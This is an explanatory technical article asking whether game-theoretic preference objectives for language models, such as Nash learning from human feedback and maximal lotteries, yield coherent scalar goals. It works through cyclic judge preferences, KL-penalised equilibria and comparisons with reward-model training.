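# Do game-theoretic preference objectives produce agents with coherent scalar goals?

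## What is a game-theoretic preference objective, and what would count as a coherent scalar goal?

A game-theoretic preference objective is a target for fine-tuning an AI model, based on head-to-head comparisons with other models. Training moves the model toward a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A policy, such as a trained language model, gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts people's comparisons into a score for each single response and then trains the model to earn high scores. The game-theoretic method doesn't use these scores, so it can work from cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

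This matters for a long-standing argument that a sufficiently rational or thoroughly trained AI agent will act as if it maximized the expected value of a single utility function. The usual reason is that an agent with cyclic preferences can end up trading in circles at a loss, so training pressure or the agent's own reflection should remove the cycles. But developers can now train a model on cyclic preferences toward a mathematically well-defined optimum. The resulting policy might still amount to an expected-utility maximizer with one goal, such as a high chance of winning against some fixed opponent, or it might keep the cycles.

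### Comparisons and scores

Raters can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, even when they could not write down a rule for good answers. Most feedback for language models therefore comes from raters who read a prompt and two responses and pick one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response y to response y′. A preference model, or judge, is a function that estimates this probability for any two responses.

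A reward model is a simpler object, which gives each single response y one number r(y). To connect such numbers with comparisons, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The probability that y wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means y wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy toward high-reward responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference policy, normally the model before this stage. Without the penalty, the best policy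 puts all its probability on the top-scoring response.

Real preferences need not fit the formula, and the fitted rewards are then a compromise. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that identifies the compromise. Suppose that the data are unlimited and that nothing restricts the number each response may receive. The fitted rewards then rank responses by their average win rate against the responses in the training sample. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in the 18th century. The proof takes the derivative of the training loss with respect to one response's reward and sets it to zero, which gives

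average win rate of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over sampled responses z.

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a higher average win rate always goes with a higher reward. This assumes the idealized case in which each score can change independently. In a real reward model, the same parameters produce all the scores, so a change that improves one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where a reward model restricted in this way ranks two responses in the wrong order even though every rater agrees on which is better.

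### How cycles arise

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) gives an example with five voters, which applies directly to five raters comparing three responses, X, Y and Z. Two raters rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. Three of the five prefer X to Y, four prefer Y to Z, and three prefer Z to X. Whichever response a developer selects, most raters prefer one specific alternative. The average-win-rate rule picks Y, which wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two, although most raters prefer X to Y.

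To match these majorities, a reward model would need r(X) > r(Y), r(Y) > r(Z) and r(Z) > r(X) all at once. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that assuming a reward function exists means assuming the options have a total order.

Consistent raters can only produce cycles of limited strength. Anyone with a fixed ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the percentages of raters who agree with each link cannot add up to more than 200. Brandt's voters reach exactly 200 (60 + 80 + 60). A judge has no such limit, because it estimates each pair separately and nothing in its training forces the estimates to match any population of consistent raters. Munos and colleagues suggest, for example, starting the judge from a language model prompted to say which of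 two answers it prefers.

Suppose a judge of this stronger kind compares three responses to a single prompt. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. These percentages total 210, but pooling consistent raters can give at most 200, so the judge itself or some individual raters must have cyclic preferences. The table shows the chance that each row's response beats each column's, counting self-comparisons as ties. It also includes the weights of the maximal lottery, which are derived in the next part.

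| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Weight in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 56.7% | 1/3 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 46.7% | 1/6 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 46.7% | 1/2 |

If the three responses appear equally often in the training data, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit gives B and C the same reward and A a reward about 0.41 higher. These rewards imply that A beats each of the others 60% of the time and that B and C are even. The judge actually prefers A to B 80% of the time, A to C 40% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. The fit understates A's lead over B, erases B's lead over C, and reverses the preference between A and C. An RLHF policy with no penalty would then always answer A, even though the judge prefers C to A.

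The ranking also depends on the sample. If 60% of the sampled responses are C, 20% are A and 20% are B, then B ranks first with an average win rate of 56%, followed by A at 50% and C at 48%. Munos and colleagues observe more generally that a reward model depends on which responses are in the data, while a judge that takes both responses as input essentially does not.

Some developers change the rule further by replacing the raters' votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this yields the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. The comparison to Copeland fits only data labeled this way, although Swamy and colleagues apply it to reward-model training in general. In the example with A, B and C, each response beats one other and loses to one, so the Copeland rule ties all three.

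### The maximal lottery

When every single response loses to some other, a developer can still look for a mixture that loses to nothing. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that a response drawn from policy π beats one drawn from policy π′. The objective is to find the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The objective is to choose the policy with the highest win rate in its worst matchup. A policy that always answers A wins 40% of the time in its worst matchup, against C. Always answering C gives 30%, against B, and always answering B gives 20%, against A. Mixing the three in the right proportions raises the worst case to 50%. No policy can guarantee more, because a rival using the same policy would win half the time.

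The proportions follow from the margins (win probability minus loss probability), which are 0.6 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A. Let a, b and c be the weights. Against a rival that always answers A, the mixture gains 0.2c and loses 0.6b, so it breaks even when c = 3b. Against a rival that always answers B, it gains 0.6a and loses 0.4c, so it breaks even when a = 2b. Since the weights must sum to one, A gets 1/3, B gets 1/6 and C gets 1/2, and the mixture then breaks even against C as well. In any three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. These weights differ from the ranking by average win rate, because C gets the most weight and three times as much as B, although B and C have the same average.

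Such a mixture always exists for a finite set of responses. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) derive this from von Neumann's minimax theorem in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. The theorem implies that, in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the highest average margin v that one player can guarantee equals the lowest cap that the other can impose on it. In the comparison game, both players have the same options, and swapping their choices reverses the sign of the margin. The most the opponent can guarantee is therefore also v, so the lowest cap on the first player is −v. Hence v = −v, and v is zero. Some mixture therefore guarantees an average margin of at least zero, which is a win probability of at least one half. This holds even if preferences are not transitive.

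Theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other head to head (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery puts probability 1 on it. The lottery therefore mixes responses only when there are cycles or ties. Even then, it tends to mix only a few. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that in analyses with up to 30 alternatives, the lottery's support (the alternatives with positive probability) had fewer than four members on average. They also note that the maximal lottery is almost always unique.

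The French mathematician Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965. Fishburn's *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984) turned them into a voting procedure that draws the winner from a lottery society likes at least as well as every other lottery. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the idea under several names, including the "GT method" (Rivest and Shen, *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*), the von Neumann winner (Dudík and colleagues) and the minimax winner (Swamy and colleagues).

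Kreweras counted only who wins each contest, while other versions count by how much, and this difference affects the probabilities. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker treat these as separate families of rules in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. Counting only wins would give A, B and C 1/3 each, as in rock-paper-scissors. The version used for language models counts margins.

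That use began with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced. NLHF first trains a judge to compare responses, then seeks the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to win those comparisons. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy that solves the NLHF problem is a maximal lottery over responses, a concept from voting theory. This result applies to the game without a penalty. In practice, developers penalize each policy for moving away from a reference policy, as in RLHF, which produces a regularized equilibrium that is always unique.

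Munos and colleagues illustrate the contrast with RLHF by imagining three types of people. Each type strongly prefers one of three responses to another and is otherwise indifferent, and these strong preferences form a cycle. Suppose that one type makes up 30.3% of the population and the others 34.8% each. A reward model gives one response a slightly higher score, and RLHF without a penalty produces a policy that always chooses that response. The equilibrium policy chooses two of the responses with probability 34.8% each and the third with probability 30.3%. A small change in the population changes the equilibrium only slightly, but it can make the RLHF policy switch from always choosing one response to always choosing another.

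*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states a modest formal guarantee, a win rate of at least one half against any other model. The win rate against a particular model can be higher. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, cites a result from Munos and colleagues in which an NLHF model beat an RLHF version of the same model 59.8% of the time at summarizing text.

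### What counts as a scalar goal

Expected utility theory gives the standard account of what it means to pursue one goal. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and Brandt explains that an agent with such a function prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which preferences over lotteries take this form. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and sufficiently small changes in probability must not overturn a strict preference. The other two conditions, transitivity and independence, matter most for cyclic preferences.

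Transitivity means that an agent that prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r. The judge in the example violates this by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Under independence, an agent that prefers lottery p to lottery q should still prefer p after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, because the added part is common to both. The judge's comparisons violate this as well. Suppose one lottery yields A a quarter of the time, another yields B a quarter of the time, and both yield C otherwise. A beats B, so independence requires the lottery with A to win more than half the time. With a separate draw from each lottery, it wins only 46.25% of the time, because A now mostly faces C and tends to lose, while B mostly faces C and tends to win. A response's value therefore depends on its opponent, which a single number per response cannot express.

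A scalar goal assigns one fixed number to each outcome, such that the agent's choices maximize the expected value of that number. A number that changes with the opponent, or with the other responses available, describes a different goal on each occasion. The numbers must also differ between at least some responses, because a function that gives every response the same number is consistent with any behavior and so predicts nothing about the agent.

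### Judge, training rule and policy

Coherence can be assessed for the judge, the training rule or the finished policy, and the answer for one does not settle the others. Likewise, coherent voters do not guarantee a coherent judge. Each of Brandt's five voters has a complete and transitive ranking, but a judge that accurately reports their majority preferences is cyclic.

Unlike the judge it draws on, the training rule ranks policies transitively, because it gives each one a single number, its worst-case win probability. In that sense the rule is an orderly target for optimization, but it is still not a scalar goal over responses. The policies that always answer A, B or C have worst-case win probabilities of 40%, 20% and 30%. If the rule scored mixtures by expected value, the maximal lottery would score 31.7%, the weighted average of those figures. Its actual worst case is 50%, because its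 wins offset its losses against any of the three responses. Reward-model training instead replaces the cyclic judge with a transitive score over responses and discards the information that does not fit.

The finished policy is a third object, and it need not contain the judge. In the example, it produces A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half the time. An agent indifferent among the three responses could produce them at the same rates. So could an agent that has cyclic preferences and hedges among the responses, or a sampler with no preferences. Halpern and colleagues similarly warn that in RLHF, a reward model's good properties need not carry over to the policy that results from optimizing it. Against any fixed opponent, each response still has a definite win probability, so there is always a candidate for the single number that the policy might be maximizing.

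## Does the trained policy maximize its win probability against a fixed opponent?

The trained policy maximizes its win probability if the opponent is a frozen copy of itself. Each response then has a fixed probability of beating a response drawn from that copy, so the policy looks like an expected-utility maximizer even when the judge's preferences are cyclic. However, without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, every response the policy produces has the same win probability, so these probabilities can't explain why it produces some responses more often than others. With the penalty, the win probabilities differ, but they then depend on the penalty and the reference policy as well as on the judge.

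### A best response to itself

The maximal lottery p is an equilibrium of the game that Munos and colleagues define, so neither player gains by switching away from it:

P(π ≻ p) ≤ P(p ≻ p) = 1/2 for every policy π.

The lottery is therefore a best response to itself. The same fact holds in terms of single responses. Write s(y) for the frozen score of response y:

s(y) = P(y ≻ p) = sum over responses z of p(z) · P(y ≻ z).

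A policy's win probability against p is its average frozen score, so p maximizes the expected value of s.

This holds for any judge and any finite number of responses. Ranking policies by their expected frozen score also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, including the two that the cyclic judge violates. Transitivity holds because s gives every response a number. Independence holds because the opponent stays the same, so mixing two policies with a common third policy adds the same amount to both averages. In the earlier example, A lost its advantage over B when both were mixed with C, but only because each lottery was the other's opponent, so the mixing also changed the opponents. Someone who saw only the policy and this fixed opponent would find no sign of a cycle.

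### Why the score does not select the policy

The frozen score turns out to be nearly empty. It equals exactly 1/2 for every response in the lottery's support and is at most 1/2 for every other response. The proof has two steps:

1. The lottery wins at least half the time against any opponent, including one that always gives response y. So y wins at most half the time against the lottery, and s(y) ≤ 1/2 for every y.
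2. The lottery wins exactly half the time against itself, so the average of s(y), weighted by p(y), is 1/2. If no number in an average exceeds 1/2 and the average is 1/2, every number with positive weight must equal 1/2.

In the running example, the lottery's weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 give these frozen scores:

- s(A) = 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5
- s(B) = 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5
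- s(C) = 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

If we add a response D that beats A 55% of the time, B 30% and C 40%, its frozen score is 0.433, so the lottery excludes it even though D beats A head to head. The score does carry some information here, because it separates D from the other three, which amounts to the goal of giving any answer except D.

The maximal lottery satisfies that goal, but so do many other policies. A policy that always answers A also wins 50% of the time against the lottery, as does one that always answers B. Yet "always A" loses to C 60% of the time, and "always B" loses to A 80% of the time. The lottery is the only policy in the example that no rival beats more than half the time, but its frozen score is no higher than theirs.

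Choosing a different scalar would not fix this. If each response has a fixed score, a mixture's expected score is a weighted average of its responses' scores, so it can reach the maximum only if every response in it does. A policy that mixes two or more responses is therefore never the only optimum of a scalar goal. An expected-utility maximizer may break ties in any ratio, including 2 to 1 to 3, but its goal does not determine the ratio. In the game, the requirement that no rival can gain an advantage determines it.

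*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that in any zero-sum game, if a player has a unique optimal strategy and it uses every available response, that strategy earns the same payoff against every response the opponent could choose.

A small change in the opponent also breaks the tie. Suppose the fixed opponent answers A 34% of the time, B 16% and C 50%, which is within one percentage point of the lottery on each response. A and B now score 0.498 and C scores 0.502. The only policy that maximizes the win probability against this opponent is "always C", which loses to B 70% of the time. An agent whose goal was to beat a fixed opponent would change its behavior completely after a tiny change in that opponent.

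### The effect of a penalty

Developers normally penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy μ, and the case for a scalar goal is then much stronger. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π, μ) = sum over y of π(y) · ln(π(y)/μ(y)).

Let π* be the regularized equilibrium, and redefine the frozen score as s(y) = P(y ≻ π*). The opponent also pays a penalty, but it does not depend on the first player's choice. The first player therefore chooses π to maximize

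sum over y of π(y) · s(y) − τ · KL(π, μ).

To find the maximum, define a new distribution q(y) = μ(y) · exp(s(y)/τ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = τ · ln(q(y)/μ(y)) + τ · ln Z. After this substitution, the terms with μ cancel and the objective becomes

τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π, q).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero when π = q and positive otherwise, so q is the only optimum. At equilibrium, π* must be a best response to itself, so

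π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(s(y)/τ).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition in terms of logits, a language model's unnormalized log-probabilities. Each response's equilibrium logit exceeds its reference logit by its win rate against the equilibrium divided by the penalty strength.

Ordinary RLHF has an optimum of this form. Halpern and colleagues give it as the reference probability times exp(reward / penalty strength). So if a developer used the frozen score as the reward and ran RLHF to its optimum with the same reference and penalty, they would get the same policy, and no other policy would do as well. Neither policy maximizes expected reward alone, because both objectives also include the penalty. But anyone who regards the reward as the goal of an RLHF policy has the same grounds for regarding the frozen score as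 the goal of this one.

The table shows the equilibrium for the running example with a uniform reference policy.

| Penalty strength τ | Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Probability | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% |
| 0.1 | Frozen score | 0.522 | 0.442 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | Probability | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.01 | Frozen score | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.503 |
| 0 (maximal lottery) | Probability | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
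| 0 (maximal lottery) | Frozen score | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At τ = 0.1, A's score is 0.080 higher than B's. Dividing by τ gives 0.80, and e^0.80 is about 2.2, which matches the ratio of 43.7% to 19.6%.

The gaps between scores shrink along with the penalty. Rearranging the equilibrium condition for two responses y and z gives

s(y) − s(z) = τ · [ln(π*(y)/μ(y)) − ln(π*(z)/μ(z))].

If the maximal lottery is unique and the reference gives every response some probability, π* approaches the lottery as τ falls to zero. If y and z are both in the lottery's support, the expression in brackets approaches a fixed number, so the gap falls to zero in proportion to τ. With a uniform reference, the limit for C and B is ln 3, or about 1.1, which accounts for the gap of 0.011 at τ = 0.01. These small gaps still affect the policy because its probabilities depend on the gaps divided by τ.

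For a response outside the support, such as D, the gap does not vanish, so the response's probability falls toward zero exponentially fast but never reaches it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) notes that any equilibrium of the penalized game has the same support as the reference policy.

The ranking of the responses changes too, even with the same judge. A scores highest at τ = 0.1, but C scores highest at τ = 0.01. The ranking depends just as much on the reference. For small τ, the formula ranks responses in the support by the ratio of their lottery probability to their reference probability. A uniform reference therefore ranks C first and B last, while a reference that gives C 80% probability, and A and B 10% each, ranks A first and C last. If the reference is the maximal lottery, all three scores are 0.5 at any τ, and the policy doesn't change.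 The scores therefore largely measure how far the equilibrium moved from the reference.

The equivalence with RLHF holds only at the settings that produced the frozen scores. A reward model is supposed to measure what is desirable regardless of the penalty, so that a developer can keep the reward and weaken the penalty. But if a developer takes the frozen scores from τ = 0.1 and runs RLHF at τ = 0.01, the optimal policy answers A 85.4% of the time, C 14.5% and B almost never, and it wins only 41% of the time against "always C". The game at τ = 0.01 gives the nearly unbeatable mixture in the table. A developer also can't write the frozen scores down in advance, because computing them requires the finished policy.

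### When the policy is an ordinary maximizer

These difficulties mostly disappear when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose the judge in the running example preferred A to C 60% of the time, instead of C to A. A would then beat both B and C, and the maximal lottery would always answer A. Against that policy, A scores 0.5, C scores 0.4 and B scores 0.2. Only A gets the top score, so "always A" is the only policy that maximizes win probability against this opponent. The gaps between these scores also remain as the penalty weakens, because the maximal lottery never answers B or C.

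Even here, the score need not represent all of the judge's preferences. It ranks C above B because C loses to A more narrowly, but the judge prefers B to C 70% of the time. This doesn't affect the optimal policy as long as A is available. With more responses, there can be a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the remaining responses. The policy then still maximizes a scalar score, even though no scalar score can represent all of the judge's preferences.

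*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes the maximal lottery as a randomized analogue of a Condorcet winner because a draw from it does at least as well as each alternative on average. But unlike a Condorcet winner, a lottery over several responses is not the unique optimum against itself.

When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a response's win rate against any fixed opponent is the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the opponent's responses z. This average rises with r(y), so the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every opponent. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove this and show that it still holds if the objective replaces each win probability with any strictly increasing function of it. In this case, the trained policy has one goal that does not depend on the opponent, and the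 same response is best under both RLHF and the game.

When the policy is restricted, RLHF and the game can favor different policies even if the judge fits Bradley–Terry perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, ln 9 (about 2.20) and ln 2 (about 0.69). Suppose a policy must give the lowest-reward response twice the probability of the highest-reward one. Under RLHF, mixing these two in that ratio is better than always giving the middle response, because the average reward is 0.73 rather than 0.69. In the game, always giving the middle response is better, because it beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. Munos and colleagues note that a KL penalty can act as a soft version of such a restriction. The penalized game still ranks responses in the same order as the reward does, but the gaps between them differ, and this affects the policy.

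### Choosing the opponent

A developer could avoid the game altogether and train a policy to beat one opponent chosen in advance. Zhang and Ranganath offer a principled reason to do so. They set two conditions that a measure of a model's quality must meet to respect comparison data. When the model and its opponent each always give one response, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. When the model, the opponent or the set of prompts is a mixture, the measure must be the weighted average of its values for the parts of the mixture. They prove that the only measures satisfying both conditions are averages of h(win probability) against a chosen opponent, where h is strictly increasing. If h(x) = x, this average is the ordinary win rate.

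The theorem's result depends largely on the averaging condition. Applied to the model, this condition requires the value of a mixture to be the weighted average of the values of its parts, which is already the expected-utility form. The worst-case win probability that defines the maximal lottery fails this condition, as the running example showed. So the theorem shows what form a scalar measure must take if we accept averaging, but it gives no independent reason to think that an equilibrium policy has a scalar goal.

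The theorem also leaves the opponent open. Outside the Bradley–Terry case, Zhang and Ranganath note, different opponents generally lead to different optimal policies. In the running example, each of the three responses is the best answer to some opponent:

- Against "always A", the best policy is "always C", which wins 60% of the time.
- Against "always B", it is "always A", which wins 80% of the time.
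- Against "always C", it is "always B", which wins 70% of the time.

Each of these policies maximizes a coherent scalar, and each loses to another response on the list. The cycle now appears only when the opponent changes. The choice of h can also change which policy is best. Against an opponent that answers B 49% of the time and C 51%, "always B" has the highest win rate, at 60.2% compared with 59.6% for "always A". If h is the log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)), "always A" scores higher because the log-odds gives extra weight to A's lopsided win over B.

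In practice, the natural fixed opponent is the model as it was before this stage of training. Munos and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning a model to summarize text, and warned that the result would generally not be the equilibrium, since some other policy might exploit it. A separate, much larger language model judged the outputs. The model trained to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time. A model trained against a blend of its current self and the starting model beat the starting model 98.2% of the time, and beat the model trained against the fixed opponent 83.7% of the time. The 98.2% is surprising because only the other model had trained specifically to beat the starting model. Imperfect optimization or the change of judge between training and testing could explain it. Munos and colleagues meant the experiment to demonstrate their method, so it is weak evidence about which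 opponent is best.

Zhang and Ranganath found more direct evidence that optimization falls short of the optimum. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to beat its own starting version on two datasets of conversations, varying the strength of the penalty, the source of the preference estimates, and h. No choice of h was consistently best. How well training minimized its loss predicted the final win rate better than any of these choices did. In one run, which trained on ordinary win rate with the same judge that later scored the results, the model won only 45% of the time, whereas an unchanged model would have won 50%. A correct mathematical account of the optimum can therefore still describe a particular trained model badly.

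### Is win probability a privileged scalar?

The game also requires choosing a payoff. Shi and colleagues replace the win probability t with a transformed payoff Ψ(t) and ask which transformations preserve the maximal lottery's best-known properties. They assume no two responses tie exactly.

One such property is Condorcet consistency, which means that the solution is always the Condorcet winner when there is one. A transformation Ψ guarantees this if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and strictly less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, so Ψ does not need to be increasing.

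Smith consistency is more demanding. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. With a Condorcet winner it has one member, and in the running example it contains A, B and C. A Smith-consistent rule only ever gives responses from this set. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

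Under the equation, one player's gain above the payoff for a tie equals the other's loss below it. Ordinary win probability and log-odds both satisfy this. The logarithm of win probability is Condorcet consistent but does not satisfy it. It also fails a weaker condition, that the gain be at least as large as the loss. Shi and colleagues show that this condition is necessary to guarantee a mixture whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Kreweras's payoff, which counts only wins and losses, is not continuous at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it is Smith consistent.

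These rules agree on which responses to allow in the running example, but not on how often to give them.

| Payoff | A | B | C | Win probability in worst matchup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Log-odds | 32.1% | 15.4% | 52.5% | 49.1% (against B) |
| Wins and losses only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% (against A) |

The weights in a three-way cycle depend on the payoff margins, so a developer who could choose any Smith-consistent Ψ could produce any mixture that gives all three some probability. Requiring Ψ to be strictly increasing would only ensure that C gets more weight than A, and A more than B. The proportions therefore depend on the exact numerical values Ψ assigns, not just on the direction of the judge's preferences or the order of their strengths.

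Errors in the judge have the same effect as changing Ψ. Shi and colleagues note that a judge that misstates the strength of preferences still leads to the Condorcet winner, as long as it gets every majority right and treats identical responses as tied. When the majority preferences form a cycle, the same errors change the mixture. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives an example in which small changes in the makeup of the population shift the lottery, even though the majority preferences keep the same direction.

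The untransformed win probability still has advantages. It is the only payoff that directly targets a win rate of at least one half against every rival. It also satisfies what voting theorists call population consistency, meaning that a lottery that is maximal for each of two groups of raters is also maximal for any weighted combination of them. This holds because combining groups averages their win probabilities. If 90% of one group and 50% of an equally large group prefer y to z, then 70% of the combined group do. Log-odds do not average this way, since the combined group's log-odds are 0.85, while the average of the two groups' log-odds is 1.10.

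*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) describes a similar axiom for games, under which any strategy that solves two games must also solve any weighted average of them. That axiom takes the payoffs as given, so it applies equally to a game with log-odds payoffs. Interpreting the numbers as shares of people does favor win probability, but this argument is weaker when the judge is a language model whose outputs do not correspond to any population.

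Horwitz and colleagues observe that even an accurate win probability loses information, because averaging treats a response that some people strongly prefer and others strongly reject like one that is broadly acceptable. They replace the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure, which can give more weight to bad outcomes. The new game still has a unique equilibrium, in which the policy is a best response to itself under a risk-adjusted score. In their experiments, these policies matched or exceeded the win rates of the ordinary method and were safer. The same judge can therefore be used to define several games, each with its own equilibrium and its own score against a fixed opponent.

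## Does one scalar goal still fit when the available responses change?

One scalar goal stops fitting if the menu (the set of available responses) changes and the developer trains a new policy for each menu. In the running example, the game picks A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C, and no scores for the three responses produce all three choices. As choices among lotteries, they still satisfy two standard consistency conditions that don't require transitivity. A reward model's ranking also changes when the model is refitted to a new menu. Developers don't retrain a deployed model for each menu, so whether users would see the cycle depends on how the model generalizes from one prompt to another.

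### The menu test

If some options are removed, the scores of the others don't change for an agent that maximizes a fixed score. The agent picks the highest-scoring option that is left.

By contrast, when only two responses are available, the maximal lottery always chooses the one that wins more than half of their comparisons. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%, so it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No fixed scores can reproduce this cycle. The frozen scores from the full menu are all 0.5, so they predict indifference on every pair.

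Each menu still has its own frozen score. On the menu {A, C}, the finished policy always answers C, and against it C scores 0.5 and A scores 0.4. On {A, B}, the finished policy always answers A, and B scores 0.2 against it. The finished policy for each menu is a best response to a fixed opponent, but that opponent changes with the menu.

A random mixture of scalar goals, where the agent draws a utility function at random before each choice and maximizes it, would not fit either. Ignoring ties, any function that ranks A first among A, B and C also ranks A first among A and C, so removing B could never make A less likely. But in the game, removing B lowers A's probability from 33.3% to zero.

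With a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, every response keeps some probability, and the test becomes a matter of degree. Take the penalty strength τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference. On the full menu, the equilibrium answers A 43.7% of the time, B 19.6% and C 36.6%. If the scores frozen on that menu were the policy's real goal, removing B would leave the ratio of A to C unchanged, because each probability is proportional to exp(score/τ). The predicted probability of A is then

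43.7 / (43.7 + 36.6) = 54%.

To find what retraining gives, let a be the probability of A in the new equilibrium on {A, C}. The scores against that equilibrium are

- s(A) = 0.5a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.1a
- s(C) = 0.6a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.1a

C's score is 0.1 higher than A's whatever a is, so the odds of A against C are exp(−0.1/0.1) = e^(−1), or about 0.37, and a is 0.37/1.37, or 27%. Under the frozen scores, the policy would favor A, but the retrained policy favors C by almost three to one.

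For any pair of responses, the gap between their scores equals the first one's win probability minus one half, so the log-odds are that gap divided by τ.

| Menu | Choice without a penalty | Retrained at τ = 0.1 | Predicted from the frozen scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A 95%, B 5% | A 69%, B 31% |
| B or C | B | B 88%, C 12% | B 35%, C 65% |
| A or C | C | C 73%, A 27% | C 46%, A 54% |

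The frozen scores get the direction wrong on two of the three menus.

Their prediction follows a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for human choice. Each option has a fixed strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options listed (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*). The odds between two options therefore don't depend on what else is listed.

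Breaking Luce's rule does not by itself show a cycle, however. Suppose the judge fits the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, retraining on pairs gives log-odds of 2.31 for the first response over the second, 2.31 for the second over the third, and 3.81 for the first over the third. Fixed scores would require the log-odds for the first over the third to be 4.62, the sum of the other two. No single set of scores fits all three log-odds, but the choices still follow a consistent ranking. The evidence for a cycle in the running example is that the favored responses form a loop across the pairs.

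### Reward models also change with the menu

A reward model passes the menu test only if the developer fits it once and keeps it. In the running example, the reward model fitted to equal numbers of A, B and C scores A 0.41 higher than B and C, which tie. On the smaller menus, the same scores rank A first whenever it is available and leave B and C tied.

If the developer instead refits the reward model on each pair, the cycle returns. With two responses, the Bradley–Terry formula can match any win probability exactly, so the fitted reward gap equals the log-odds of the judge's preference. A scores 1.39 above B, B scores 0.85 above C, and C scores 0.41 above A. Reward training then picks the same response from each pair as the game does.

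The ranking changes because B's share of the data changes. A's average win rate exceeds C's by 0.6b − 0.1, where b is B's fraction of the sampled responses. The fitted reward therefore ranks A above C if B makes up more than a sixth of the sample, and C above A if it makes up less. B affects the ranking only because A beats it more often than C does.

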